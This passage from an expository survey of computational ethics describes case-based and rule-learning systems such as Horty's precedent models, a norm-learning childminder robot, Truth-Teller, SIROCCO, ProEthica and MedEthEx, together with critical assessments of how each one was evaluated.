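| 1 | Supreme Court | p1, d1, d2 | Plaintiff | None, because decision 3 overruled it |
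| 2 | Court of Appeal | p1, p3, d1, d2 | Plaintiff | None, because decision 3 overruled it and the new plaintiff lacks p3 |
| 3 | Supreme Court | p1, p3, d1, d2 | Defendant | None, because the new plaintiff has p2 |
| 4 | Court of Appeal | p1, d1, d2 | Plaintiff | Binds, although it was *per incuriam* |
| 5 | Court of Appeal | p1, p2, d1 | Defendant | Binds |
| New | High Court | p1, p2, d1, d2 | ? | |

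Decision 4 ignored the Supreme Court's ruling in decision 3, on facts that were even worse for the plaintiff. The Court of Appeal could therefore depart from decision 4 in decision 5. The High Court, which ranks lower, is bound by both decisions 4 and 5, which conflict. Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by following the most recent decision of the highest court, so the defendant wins. They prove that this rule gives a single answer whenever at least one precedent binds and no two of the relevant decisions date from the same time. The timing condition matters because they treat decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous if the later court could not have read the earlier judgment.

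Gabriel Broughton had already combined court rank with precedent in 2019, using something like the strict model for the decisions of higher courts and a looser one between courts of equal rank. But in his version, if even one decision violates a higher court's precedent, the case base still can't require any decision in a new case.

The solution works for courts because everyone accepts their ranks and the dates of their decisions. It doesn't depend on the content of the decisions, so the High Court would have to follow decision 5 even if decision 4 were better reasoned. In ethics, a program may have contradictory verdicts from two experts, neither of whom outranks the other, and the later verdict isn't necessarily the more considered one.

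### Norms for a robot childminder

In 2022, Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed that machines could acquire norms the way the common law does. Designers who write a machine's norms as rules have to foresee every complication, and if a program learns the norms through machine learning instead, it is hard to tell which ones it has learned. The University of Maryland's *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), the announcement of a talk by Canavotto, describes a hybrid of the two approaches. People build up the norms piecemeal by making decisions about particular circumstances, and many people can share the work. One possible application is a robot that looks after children.

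Suppose such a robot looks after a boy who wants to visit a neighbour. It is getting dark, but an adult is at home next door. The robot asks his mother, who says yes because of the adult. A week later the situation is the same, except that the boy has a cough, and his father says no because of the cough. The robot now has two rankings. The next time it is dark, the adult is at home and the boy is well, the robot can let him go without asking. If he has a cough and it is his best friend's birthday, neither decision covers the situation and the robot has to ask.

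The parents never have to agree on how to bring up children. The father may think the mother is too lenient, and he can still refuse as long as he doesn't give the darkness as his reason. The robot can also explain what it does by citing the mother's decision, whereas most learned systems can't offer this kind of explanation.

The difficulties of the legal models also apply to the robot. It has to recognise a cough, and someone has to decide that a cough is worth recording. If the parents contradict each other, the robot has no equivalent of a supreme court to settle the conflict, and under Horty's definition it would have to both allow and forbid everything from then on. It may also have to ask very often, at least at the beginning. The announcement promises a formal account, the childminder example and some open questions, but no trial results.

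Horty also co-leads AXAIS. According to the Viennese research fund WWTF, the project aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can apply and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions. The second aim is closer to the 2022 proposal, because a traffic code already consists of rules.

Another way to avoid constant questions is to estimate how much each reason weighs. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, cites Canavotto and Horty on the obscurity of learned norms, but its program assigns numbers to reasons, whereas Horty's model only ranks them. The program tries many sets of weights, keeps those that best reproduce the known verdicts, and varies them to produce new candidates. After training on 200 cases involving 50 different considerations, it gave the right verdict in roughly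 90 per cent of new cases. Accuracy stayed at that level when the researchers gave each training verdict a 40 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, whereas a model that needs consistency would have failed.

The cases, however, were artificial. The researchers generated them from the kind of weighted reasons that the program was designed to find, so the test shows that it can recover such weights where they exist, but not that people's moral verdicts follow any. Random errors are also less of a problem for the program than a prejudice that many judges share, because random errors cancel out. When the researchers skipped the learning and gave every consideration the same weight, they still got between 62 and 73 per cent of the verdicts right. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the description of each case, which listed the reasons, the action each one favoured or opposed,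 and the circumstances that strengthened or cancelled it. For real cases, Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that experts such as professional ethicists could supply these descriptions.

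## Truth-Teller: comparing the reasons in two moral dilemmas

Someone facing a moral dilemma seldom has a verdict to cite, as a lawyer does in a trade secret case, and may only be able to compare it with other dilemmas that look similar. Bruce McLaren and Ashley wrote Truth-Teller at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s to make such comparisons. The program takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and prints a few paragraphs on the reasons they share and where the reasons differ in strength, without recommending an action in either.

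McLaren says in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2006) that reasoning about ethical dilemmas is as difficult as any task in artificial intelligence. According to a 2011 book chapter with the same title, this is partly because ethical principles are too abstract to apply by deduction, philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and every theory needs simplifying assumptions before anyone can program it. Truth-Teller works with particular reasons for and against telling the truth rather than with ethical theories.

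### How the program records a dilemma

McLaren and Ashley describe each dilemma to the program in four parts:

- The actors are the person who has to decide, the person who would hear the truth, and anyone else whom the decision affects.
- The relationships between the actors come from a list of about 80, such as family, commercial and professional ones. The program groups these under more abstract types, such as relationships of high trust, minimal trust or authority.
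- The possible actions always include telling the truth and some way of not telling it, either lying or keeping silent. Some dilemmas also have a way around the choice. If Rick knows that his father is having an affair, for instance, he can talk to his father before he decides whether to tell his mother.
- The reasons are whatever speaks for each action, including selfish considerations.

McLaren and Ashley arranged the reasons in a hierarchy based on *Lying*, a book by the philosopher Sissela Bok. Four general reasons are at the top: fairness, veracity (truthfulness), producing benefit and avoiding harm. Every other reason comes under one of these. Each reason has three attributes: how critical the consequences are, whether it is altruistic and whether an ethical principle supports it.

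The format does not record what the person did or ought to have done. Truth-Teller's cases are therefore undecided, and anything they contribute must come from comparing them.

### Victor and Terry

McLaren and Ashley demonstrate the program on two dilemmas. Victor is a young lawyer with his own business, and a client needs a complex transaction of a kind he has never handled. Should he tell the client? Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months too old for the league. Should he ignore it? The program starts with these reasons:

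| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| For telling the truth | The client's right to know about his inexperience; the client's right to information as a consumer; possible future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Fairness to the other teams under the rules of the game; an example of honesty for the children |
| For keeping silent | Money for Victor; professional status for Victor | A competitive advantage for Terry and his team; sparing Sammie distress |

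In the first phase, alignment, the program looks for reasons in one dilemma that correspond to reasons in the other. Victor's and Terry's dilemmas have no specific reason in common, so it looks higher in the hierarchy. The client's two rights to information and the rules of baseball all come under fairness, so the dilemmas share a reason for telling the truth. Money, status and competitive advantage come under producing benefit, so they also share a reason for silence. Terry's wish to set an example has no counterpart in Victor's dilemma, so the program marks it as a distinction.

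In the second phase, qualification, the program estimates how strong the reasons are. It gives these values to two of the reasons it matched under fairness:

| | Client's right to know of Victor's inexperience | Fairness under the rules of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Trust between the people involved | High | Average |
| Duty between them | High | Average |
| Altruistic | Yes | Yes |
| Supported by a principle | Yes | Yes |
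| Criticality of the consequences | Average | Average |

Trust and duty come from the relationships. A client depends on a lawyer more than the players on other teams depend on Terry.

One reason is stronger than another if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Its consequences are more critical.
2. It is stronger in at least one of the other four respects (trust, duty, altruism and principle) and weaker in none of them.

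Victor's reason is stronger than Terry's by the second condition, because its values for trust and duty are higher and the rest are equal. But the rule can also leave two reasons unranked. Suppose the program gave the same high trust and duty values to Victor's hope of winning the client's goodwill, since it concerns the same relationship. That hope would have higher trust and duty values than Terry's respect for the rules, but lower values for altruism and principle, so neither reason would be stronger. For a similar reason, HYPO could not rank the moped and the wheelchair.

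Taken literally, the rule also allows each of two reasons to be stronger than the other. This could happen if one had more critical consequences while the other was ahead on trust and not behind on anything else. McLaren and Ashley presumably meant the second condition to apply only when the consequences are equally critical. On that reading, criticality takes priority over everything else, so a selfish reason with critical consequences outranks an altruistic, principled one without them.

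The third phase, marshaling, selects what to put in the text. The program first assigns the pair to one of five contexts:

| Context | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Comparable dilemmas, similar reasons | The dilemmas share reasons both for telling the truth and for not telling it |
| Comparable dilemmas, similar stakes | The possible consequences are critical in both |
| Comparable reasons | They share reasons for only one of the two actions |
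| Incomparable dilemmas, different reasons | They share no reason for the same action |
| Incomparable dilemmas, different stakes | The possible consequences are much more critical in one |

Victor and Terry belong in the first row. For such pairs, the program presents the similarities and then gives arguments about which person has the stronger reasons for telling the truth. The match under fairness appears in both parts because the reasons are similar in general terms but differ in strength on closer inspection. In the last phase, interpretation, the program turns the selected material into English using a network of sentence patterns with a separate branch for each context.

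The resulting text has one argument that Victor has the better grounds, which is the higher level of trust and duty between him and his client. It has four arguments for Terry:

- He would set the children an example of honesty.
- His reason for silence is weaker, since the team's competitive advantage is probably small.
- Principles support all his reasons for telling the truth, whereas Victor's hope of goodwill is unprincipled.
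- All his reasons for telling the truth are altruistic, whereas Victor's hope of goodwill is selfish.

The last two arguments both rest on Victor's hope of goodwill, which is a reason for him to tell the truth. If McLaren and Ashley had left it out of the input, Victor would have had one fewer reason to be honest, and half of the arguments that Terry had the better grounds would have disappeared. Victor's mixed motive hardly weakens the case for telling the truth, though it may well make him less admirable.

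The text omits two reasons from the input: the client might come to harm if Victor keeps quiet, and Sammie would be upset if Terry spoke up. Both would have helped Victor's side, since the first is a reason for telling the truth that Terry lacks and the second is a reason for silence that Victor lacks. Someone who read only the text would think the comparison more lopsided than it is.

### Victor and Josh

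Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer on the run. The man has killed two of his three former wives, and he asks Josh where the third, Judy, lives. She is Josh's neighbour. When McLaren and Ashley had the program compare this dilemma with Victor's, it put the pair in the last of the five contexts. The program's text opens with the difference in stakes and describes the dilemmas as difficult to compare. It gives Josh's reasons for not telling the truth (Judy's life is in danger, and her murder would distress her family), then lists Victor's less critical reasons for and against. It does not argue that either Josh or Victor has better grounds for honesty.

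This change of format is sensible, since a list of detailed parallels between a nervous lawyer and a man face to face with a murderer would be absurd. Josh's dilemma could still be very useful to a casuist, because Strong's procedure requires a paradigm in which not telling the truth would be justifiable, and few people would insist that Josh give the man Judy's address. Comparing Victor with Josh would then show that Victor lacks Josh's justification, because Victor's silence protects only himself. Truth-Teller prints the material for this argument but does not make the argument itself.

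### From a comparison to a decision

If people already agree about one of the two dilemmas, a comparison can help someone decide the other. Suppose everyone accepts that Victor must tell his client. If Terry's grounds for honesty were stronger in every respect, Terry would have to report Sammie's age too, by the same a fortiori reasoning that makes a precedent binding in the result model. But the program found arguments on both sides, so agreeing that Victor must tell his client doesn't establish that Terry must report Sammie's age. Someone would still have to weigh a client's trust in a lawyer against the example a coach sets for children.

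Victor has to choose between telling the truth and keeping silent. Truth-Teller compares his reasons with Terry's, but it has no step for weighing his reasons for each option against each other.

The program is also less neutral between moral theories than its modest output suggests. It treats an altruistic reason as stronger than a selfish one, other things being equal, whereas a strict utilitarian would count a dollar for Victor the same as a dollar for his client. It also lets critical consequences override every other consideration, and someone who thinks lying is always wrong would reject that. Most people probably share both attitudes in some form, but McLaren and Ashley built them into the rule for comparing reasons rather than having the program learn them from cases.

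### Five ethicists grade the comparisons

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade Truth-Teller's work. The five included Carson Strong and Matthew Keefer, who published a study with Ashley the following year. In the first experiment, the ethicists received 20 texts that the program had written about randomly selected pairs of dilemmas, mixed with two texts by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. They knew that people had written some of the texts, but not how many or which. McLaren and Ashley told them to grade the texts like short answers by college undergraduates and to overlook clumsy wording unless it badly damaged the substance.

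In the second experiment the ethicists read five comparisons of Victor's dilemma with five others, including Terry's and Josh's, and gave one set of marks to all five together. These were the average marks out of 10:

| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 program texts on random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 human texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 program texts on Victor, marked as a set | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

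The better of the two human texts had the highest average on every measure. The other averaged about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, calculated from the published figures, and two of the program's texts scored higher on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley conclude that the program's comparisons are mostly reasonable but not as good as people's, and they call the program "somewhat successful".

McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that two human texts are too few for a proper comparison, and that the people may have had easier dilemmas, since they and the program wrote about different pairs. McLaren and Ashley thought a stricter experiment would be premature because they mainly wanted criticism that would help them improve the program.

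Context sensitivity received the lowest mark in the first experiment and the highest in the second. McLaren and Ashley attribute this at least partly to the format, since a grader who sees the same dilemma compared with five others can more easily notice that the program adapts its approach. That seems likely for pairs as different as Terry's and Josh's. But one mark for a set of five texts is a different measurement from the average of 20 separate marks, and the improvement is less than one point. The ethicists graded only the comparisons, and neither experiment tested whether reading them would help Victor or Terry make a better decision.

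### Doubtful matches and missing "what ifs"

The ethicists tended to question matches the program made high in the hierarchy. One of them doubted that a gain in professional status should be matched with a financial gain as "producing benefit". McLaren and Ashley consider two explanations. The hierarchy may lack a more informative intermediate category that covers both gains, such as selfish benefits from one's job, or people may usually look for exact matches when they think about moral dilemmas. They do not settle when an abstract match is interesting at all.

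With only four reasons at the top, two dilemmas can easily share one, and a reader may learn very little about either dilemma from it. The comparison also depends heavily on where the designers put each reason. Someone might think that lawyers should disclose their inexperience because clients could suffer from it, and so file the client's rights to information under avoiding harm. Victor and Terry would then share no reason for telling the truth, and the program would lose its only argument for Victor. CATO's factor hierarchy also depended on how its designers grouped factors, but they could at least draw on an established body of trade secret law.

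Several ethicists also complained that the program doesn't consider hypothetical variations. It treats the description of a dilemma as fixed, whereas a person would want to know whether Victor could consult an experienced colleague, or whether Sammie's age had affected any games. HYPO could vary its cases because its dimensions specified which facts to change. McLaren and Ashley considered adding something similar, but thought it would take a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and actors. In the meantime, users could think of a variation themselves, enter Victor's dilemma with and without the colleague, and have the program compare the two versions.

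Ashley and Keefer (1996), in *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction*, found that changing the description of such a dilemma is an important part of how people reason about it. They gave 12 dilemmas about disclosing information to 14 high school students and six graduate students of medical ethics. Some answers treated a single general principle as decisive. Others, especially those from the high school students, appealed to consequences. A more demanding strategy, which Ashley and Keefer associate with experienced reasoners, is to work out what the obligations of the person's role require in the circumstances. This can involve stating conditions that the story leaves open or proposing a course of action it does not mention.

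In one dilemma, a doctor named Lewis has an elderly patient with high blood pressure who needs more than three days of rest away from her demanding family. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, will pay for only three days in hospital. Lewis must decide whether to report a more serious condition than she has. One graduate student answered that this would cheat everyone who pays for the system, and that a difficult family was a matter for social services. Another began with the doctor's duty to provide adequate care and looked for ways to avoid lying, such as a hospital fund for free care, a nursing home, or a different but correct diagnosis with longer coverage. This student said that if all of these failed and the patient's medical interests required it, Lewis should report the more serious condition and explain to her why.

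Truth-Teller can compare alternative actions if someone enters them, but it could not have proposed the free care fund. The two students also disagreed about the verdict, although both were studying medical ethics in the same programme. One ruled out the false report and the other allowed it as a last resort. A system that stored Dr Lewis's dilemma as a decided case would need one of these verdicts, but Truth-Teller could compare the dilemma with Victor's without either.

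## SIROCCO: giving principles meaning through the cases that applied them

The two students who disagreed about Dr Lewis had no authority to settle the matter, but American engineers have something closer to a court. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a code of ethics, and its Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on whether engineers in particular situations followed it. *Trusty Guide Helps Students Find Their Way on the Ethical Path* (Ingraham and Siegel, 2019) describes the board's public database, which then held over 600 cases spanning about 60 years. Anyone can search it by topic, year or keyword.

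McLaren and Ashley used these opinions to build SIROCCO, the System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes. An engineer or a student describes a new situation, and the program suggests relevant code provisions and past cases. Like Truth-Teller, it leaves the verdict to the user, but it works from cases that have already been decided.

### Two ways to define a principle

The NSPE code requires engineers to hold the safety of the public paramount. Engineers are unlikely to object to this principle, but it doesn't specify how small a crack must be before they can ignore it, or whether they may break a promise of confidentiality to report a large one.

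One remedy would be an intensional definition, which states the necessary and sufficient conditions for the principle to apply. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, considers it difficult, if not impossible, to define principles this way so that people can apply them by deduction. Under one possible definition, an engineer violates the safety provision if and only if she knows of a danger to the public, could report it and does not. People would still have to decide how likely the harm must be to count as a danger, whether a strong suspicion counts as knowledge, and whether it is enough to report the problem to the client who caused it. Each answer brings in further open-textured terms.

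The alternative is an extensional definition, which fixes what a principle means by listing the situations to which it has been applied. In mathematics, an extensional definition such as "2, 3, 5 and 7" can pick out the same set as an intensional one such as "the prime numbers below ten." But a list of ethics cases is never complete, because it contains only the situations that have come before the board. The list alone doesn't settle what the principle requires in a new situation, since somebody still has to judge whether that situation is enough like the listed ones. McLaren therefore hypothesizes only that extensionally defined principles and the cases that experts cite can help predict which principles and cases might be relevant to a new problem.

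### How an opinion ties a provision to facts

When experts explain a decision, they often connect a principle to the specific facts that made it apply. McLaren calls this operationalizing the principle. Two invented opinions show what it involves:

| | Girder opinion | Paint opinion |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineer found | Cracked girders in a footbridge | An overpriced contract for painting a footbridge |
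| What the owner did when she told him | Nothing | Nothing |
| What she did next | Kept quiet, because her report was confidential | Kept quiet, because her report was confidential |
| The board's view | She should have told the authorities | She acted properly |
| Its reason | The cracks endangered the public, and safety outweighs confidentiality | Nobody was in danger, so only confidentiality applied |

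In the girder opinion, the board applied the safety provision to a hazard that the owner refused to deal with, and ranked safety above confidentiality in those circumstances. The paint opinion shows that waste alone is not enough for the provision to apply. If the board later cites the girder opinion in a dispute about a faulty lift, it extends the provision a little further.

After investigating hundreds of professional ethics opinions, McLaren and Ashley (2000) hypothesised in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* that the explanations in those opinions had defined the principles extensionally over time. A board can do this without setting out to define anything, just as the three judges in the trade secret example built up a ranking of factors without a theory of trade secrets.

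SIROCCO uses the board's links between provisions and facts only to find material for the user to consider. Unlike the reasons in Horty's reason model, these links are not binding, so the program can return two conflicting opinions and leave the user to deal with the conflict.

In the disputes over wild animals, people could agree on verdicts while holding different principles. Engineers with a professional code start from a principle they all accept but may disagree about what it requires, like the people in Sunstein's example who all condemn murder but are divided over abortion. The board's opinions provide agreement on particular situations, or at least a decision about them. An engineer who thinks of public safety as lives saved and one who thinks of it as a promise her profession has made can both use the girder opinion.

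### From the facts to a list of suggestions

SIROCCO needs its cases in a form it can compare. In *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, McLaren and Ashley (1999) describe a "limited but expressive language" for this and a web tool for entering cases. Limiting the language helps the program match similar cases that people would otherwise word differently. If one person writes that an engineer "concealed" a defect and another that he "did not mention" it, a program that treats these as different acts will miss the similarity. The web tool was meant to make people's descriptions somewhat more consistent, and McLaren and Ashley also tested how sensitive the first phase of retrieval was to small variations in a description.

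The language records the order of events, which CATO's lists of factors leave out. That order can determine whether an engineer did anything wrong. She did what the board asks if she wrote to the authorities while people were still crossing the footbridge, but not if she sent the same letter after it had fallen. A list of the facts would contain a hazard, a warning and a collapse in both cases.

Suppose an engineer surveys the heating of a school and discovers that the boiler leaks carbon monoxide. The head teacher does nothing about it and asks her to keep the report private, and she agrees. With the two invented opinions as its case base, a program that uses the board's links could get from these facts to a list of suggestions as follows:

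1. The user enters the events in order, in the program's vocabulary: the engineer discovers a hazard, tells the client, gets no action from him and tells nobody else.
2. The program looks for past cases with a similar description. The girder opinion has the same sequence of events. The paint opinion has most of it, but without a hazard.
3. For each similar case, the program checks which provisions the board tied to the facts that match. In the girder opinion these are safety and confidentiality.
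4. It suggests both provisions, together with the girder opinion as a precedent.

Searching for the words of the new case would work badly here because the girder opinion does not mention a boiler, a school or carbon monoxide. The search would probably rank an opinion about an engineer who took a commission from a boiler manufacturer above it, although that case is about conflicts of interest.

The procedure does not settle the hardest question, which is whether a difference between the new case and a precedent matters. The head teacher might point out that he had already ordered a new boiler for the following month, and somebody would have to decide whether this distinguishes the girder opinion. Retrieval can find the right precedent for the engineer, but she then has to argue, as a lawyer would, about whether it applies.

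### Testing the links

McLaren tested the hypothesis in two experiments. One was an ablation experiment, which measures how a system performs with a part removed. It compared SIROCCO with a version that did not use the operationalization information, meaning the board's links between principles and facts. The other compared SIROCCO with a program that searched the full text of the opinions and also lacked these links. SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and cases better than either, which agrees with what McLaren and Ashley had reported three years earlier.

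The ablation is better evidence for extensional definition than the comparison with full-text search, because the two versions of SIROCCO differed only in what the hypothesis is about. In the comparison with full-text search, SIROCCO had both the board's links and case descriptions that people had written for it in a special language, and either could have helped. But this comparison matters more to anyone deciding whether to build such a system. Full-text search doesn't require anyone to transcribe the cases, so SIROCCO has to outperform it by enough to justify that work.

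These experiments measure how well SIROCCO predicts what the board would cite. That is a sensible target for a tool that engineers use to find out how their profession would look at a problem, but it doesn't show what an engineer ought to do. In the boiler case, a perfect prediction would list both safety and confidentiality, which conflict. A list of relevant provisions also doesn't show which ones the engineer violated, since a board may discuss a provision only to explain why she complied with it.

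The score also depends on the board's own habits. If its members tended to overlook a provision they should have considered, a program that overlooked it too would score better than one that suggested it. The score can also be too low, because the board cites only a few of the many precedents that would serve, and a program gets no credit for suggesting an equally good one that the board didn't mention. An expert who read the program's suggestions might therefore judge them better or worse than the score indicates.

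### ProEthica: a language model transcribes the cases

People had to translate SIROCCO's cases into its special language. Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber at Drexel University have built a system that gives most of this work to a large language model. According to *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026), the system builds on McLaren's approach of defining ethical principles through specific cases. It uses the same source as SIROCCO, the opinions of the NSPE's board.

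An earlier paper, *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025), explains why ProEthica is designed this way. Language models can refer to professional codes, but they also invent material and give inconsistent answers. ProEthica therefore ties its conclusions to identifiable precedents. It finds these partly by comparing texts for similarity and partly through an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things a case can contain and how they are related. It also checks the model's output against professional norms written as constraints and against a standard sequence from legal analysis (facts, issues, rules, analysis, conclusion). Rauch regards SIROCCO's ontology as tailored to engineering and wants one that can extend to medicine and law.

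The vocabulary has nine components. Rauch and Weber demonstrate it on NSPE Case 24-2, which concerns the use of artificial intelligence in engineering practice. The system extracted the following from the text of the opinion:

| Component | Number found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | 4 | Engineer |
| States | 16 | The engineer lacks competence in AI |
| Resources | 29 | Provision II.1.a of the NSPE code |
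| Principles | 18 | Hold public safety paramount |
| Obligations | 18 | Verify designs that AI has generated |
| Constraints | 18 | The engineer cannot certify work beyond her competence |
| Capabilities | 20 | The engineer can hire specialists |
| Events | 3 | The client requests an AI design |
| Actions | 7 | The engineer uses AI without verifying the result |

(The numbers add up to 133, while Rauch and Weber give the total as 134.)

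The model extracts information in three passes: first the context (roles, states and resources), then the norms (principles, obligations, constraints and capabilities), and finally events and actions. In the last pass, it also found 12 temporal relations, such as a request preceding a decision, and six causal chains, including one from the engineer's lack of competence to the violation of an obligation.

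In Rauch and Weber's scheme, a role generates abstract principles, and the principles specify concrete obligations. This is another form of operationalization. "Hold public safety paramount" could apply to almost anything an engineer does, whereas "verify designs that AI has generated" is a specific task she can carry out. Once a case like this is in the case base, the duty to check AI output becomes part of the code's meaning, although the people who first wrote of public safety almost certainly did not have it in mind.

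After each pass, a user reviews the results. In the demonstration, the user edited five definitions, approved three new classes for the vocabulary and adjusted one causal chain. This took much less work than transcribing an opinion by hand. But a single demonstration can't show whether there were so few corrections to the 133 items because the model was mostly right or because the reviewer mostly trusted its output.

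Eighteen principles are a lot for a single opinion. SIROCCO relied on links that the board itself had made. These were useful partly because they were selective, since a board that ties one provision to one fact has judged that the others matter less. A model that lists every principle that could bear on the case may obscure this judgement. ProEthica's next stage partly counteracts this by looking for conflicts. In Case 24-2 it found two tensions between principles, including one between efficiency and competence, and two conflicts between obligations, including one between delivering on time and validating the work. It also listed five things the engineer could have done instead, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. The last stage arranges the case as an interactive timeline with decision points and compares it with 23 similar precedents.

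One of ProEthica's labels for Case 24-2 describes it as a violation of the boundary of AI competence, which sounds like a verdict. The model may have picked up the violation from the board, because the case text includes the board's analysis and conclusions as well as the facts. The factors in Brüninghaus and Ashley's program for predicting trade secret disputes had a similar weakness. Decided cases are the right material for building a case base, as Rauch and Weber do. But a practising engineer's dilemma comes without an analysis, and Rauch and Weber plan to add an interface for situations that users describe themselves.

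*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026), the doctoral dissertation that followed in June, evaluates the system in two studies. The first used the same kind of task as McLaren's experiments, recovering the precedents that the board had cited. Rauch compared retrieval based on the case components with retrieval based on embeddings of each opinion's sections. An embedding turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The component-based method recovered the cited precedents at higher rates.

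This baseline is harder to beat than a search for matching words, because an embedding can capture that a leaking boiler and a cracked girder are both hazards. The result therefore suggests that a structured description of a case is still useful even though programs can now compare the meanings of whole passages. How well the result applies to an undecided dilemma depends on how much of each opinion the program could use in its search, since a board's discussion contains clues to the precedents the board has in mind.

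ProEthica uses the extracted components to produce five views of a case. In the second study, evaluators with engineering training found each view helpful for analysing a case. Evaluators can find a tidy presentation helpful even if it contains mistakes, so a stronger test would give engineers an undecided case, let only some of them use the views, and compare both groups' conclusions with the board's.

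## GenEth: deriving a principle from cases on which ethicists agree

SIROCCO never turns the girder opinion into a general rule about public safety, so an engineer still has to judge whether her own situation is similar enough. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, wanted machines that could act without a person making that judgment. In *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson 2014), they argue that for a large set of actions, nobody could list every case in which one is preferable to another, so a machine needs an intensional definition, in the form of a rule. To derive the rule, they collect ethicists' verdicts on dilemmas the ethicists agree about, and a program searches for a rule that reproduces those verdicts and extends to dilemmas the ethicists were not asked about.

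### From one duty to several

The Andersons began with a single theory, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program that applied it. For each person an action would affect, the user estimated the pleasure on a scale from −2 to 2 and its likelihood as 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person, added the results and recommended the action with the highest total. Anderson and colleagues abandoned utilitarianism because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists consider wrong.

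Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. He offered no procedure beyond intuition for resolving conflicts between them. Anderson and colleagues object that people could then rationalise whatever they felt like doing by declaring the convenient duty the weightier one.

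They propose to learn the missing procedure from conflicts on which ethicists agree, test it on further cases, and revise it if the ethicists reject one of its verdicts. This going back and forth between cases and principles is John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium.

### MedEthEx: a rule from four verdicts

MedEthEx, their first program of this kind, deals with one dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and a healthcare worker has to decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. All three come from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which also includes a fourth principle, justice.

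A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Each action gets a score from −2 to 2 on each duty. The program then subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. It learned from these four cases:

| The patient refuses | Fully autonomous? | Better action | Difference in nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy |
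|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Yes | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
| Medicine that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | No | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | No | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
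| Safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, apparently because he is depressed | No | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

The verdicts came from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. MedEthEx reversed each case to obtain four negative examples and applied inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules covering the positive examples and excluding the negative ones. Under the rule it found, one action is preferable to another if at least one of these clauses holds:

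1. Its advantage in autonomy is at least 3.
2. Its advantage is at least −1 in nonmaleficence, −3 in beneficence and −1 in autonomy.
3. Its advantage is at least 1 in nonmaleficence and −2 in autonomy.
4. Its advantage is at least 3 in beneficence and −2 in autonomy.

Under the principle, a healthcare worker should try again to change a patient's mind if his refusal is not fully autonomous and would either cause him any harm or deprive him of a significant benefit. Otherwise, she should accept the refusal.

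A weighted sum could not have produced both verdicts. Let h, b and a be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The chemotherapy verdict requires h + b > a, while the antibiotic verdict requires 3a > 4(h + b). Together they imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible because a is positive.

There are 18 possible cases, because harm and lost benefit each have three levels and the refusal either is or is not fully autonomous (3 × 3 × 2). Anderson and colleagues credit their method with covering 14 of these cases from only the other four. But 12 of the 14 follow from the four verdicts by a fortiori reasoning. For example, if a doctor should accept an autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one with less at stake, which settles eight cases.

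The other two are refusals that are not fully autonomous and would lose the patient no benefit, but one would cause some harm and the other severe harm. MedEthEx recommends trying again in both. A different rule would fit all four verdicts just as well. It would give one point for some harm or some lost benefit and two points for severe harm or a significant lost benefit, and recommend trying again when a refusal that is not fully autonomous scores at least two. Under this rule, the doctor would accept the refusal that causes only some harm.

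This matters because Anderson and colleagues take their result to support Ross's view that avoiding harm weighs more than doing good. Under the points rule, the two weigh the same. In the chemotherapy case, harm and lost benefit occur together, just as the duck hunter's livelihood and his ownership of the land did, so we can't tell from the verdict whether some harm would be enough by itself. Anderson and colleagues count all 14 remaining cases as ones the rule gets right, so their ethicist evidently thought some harm was enough. If so, the support for Ross comes from this further judgement, not from the four judgements used to train the program. They acknowledge that other rules could cover the same cases, and that their program is biased towards constraining as few duties as possible.

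### GenEth's vocabulary

In MedEthEx the duties and their scales were fixed before training began. GenEth, its successor, starts without any and obtains them from an ethicist, one case at a time. It represents a dilemma in these terms:

- A feature is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm. An integer gives the degree to which it is present (positive) or absent (negative).
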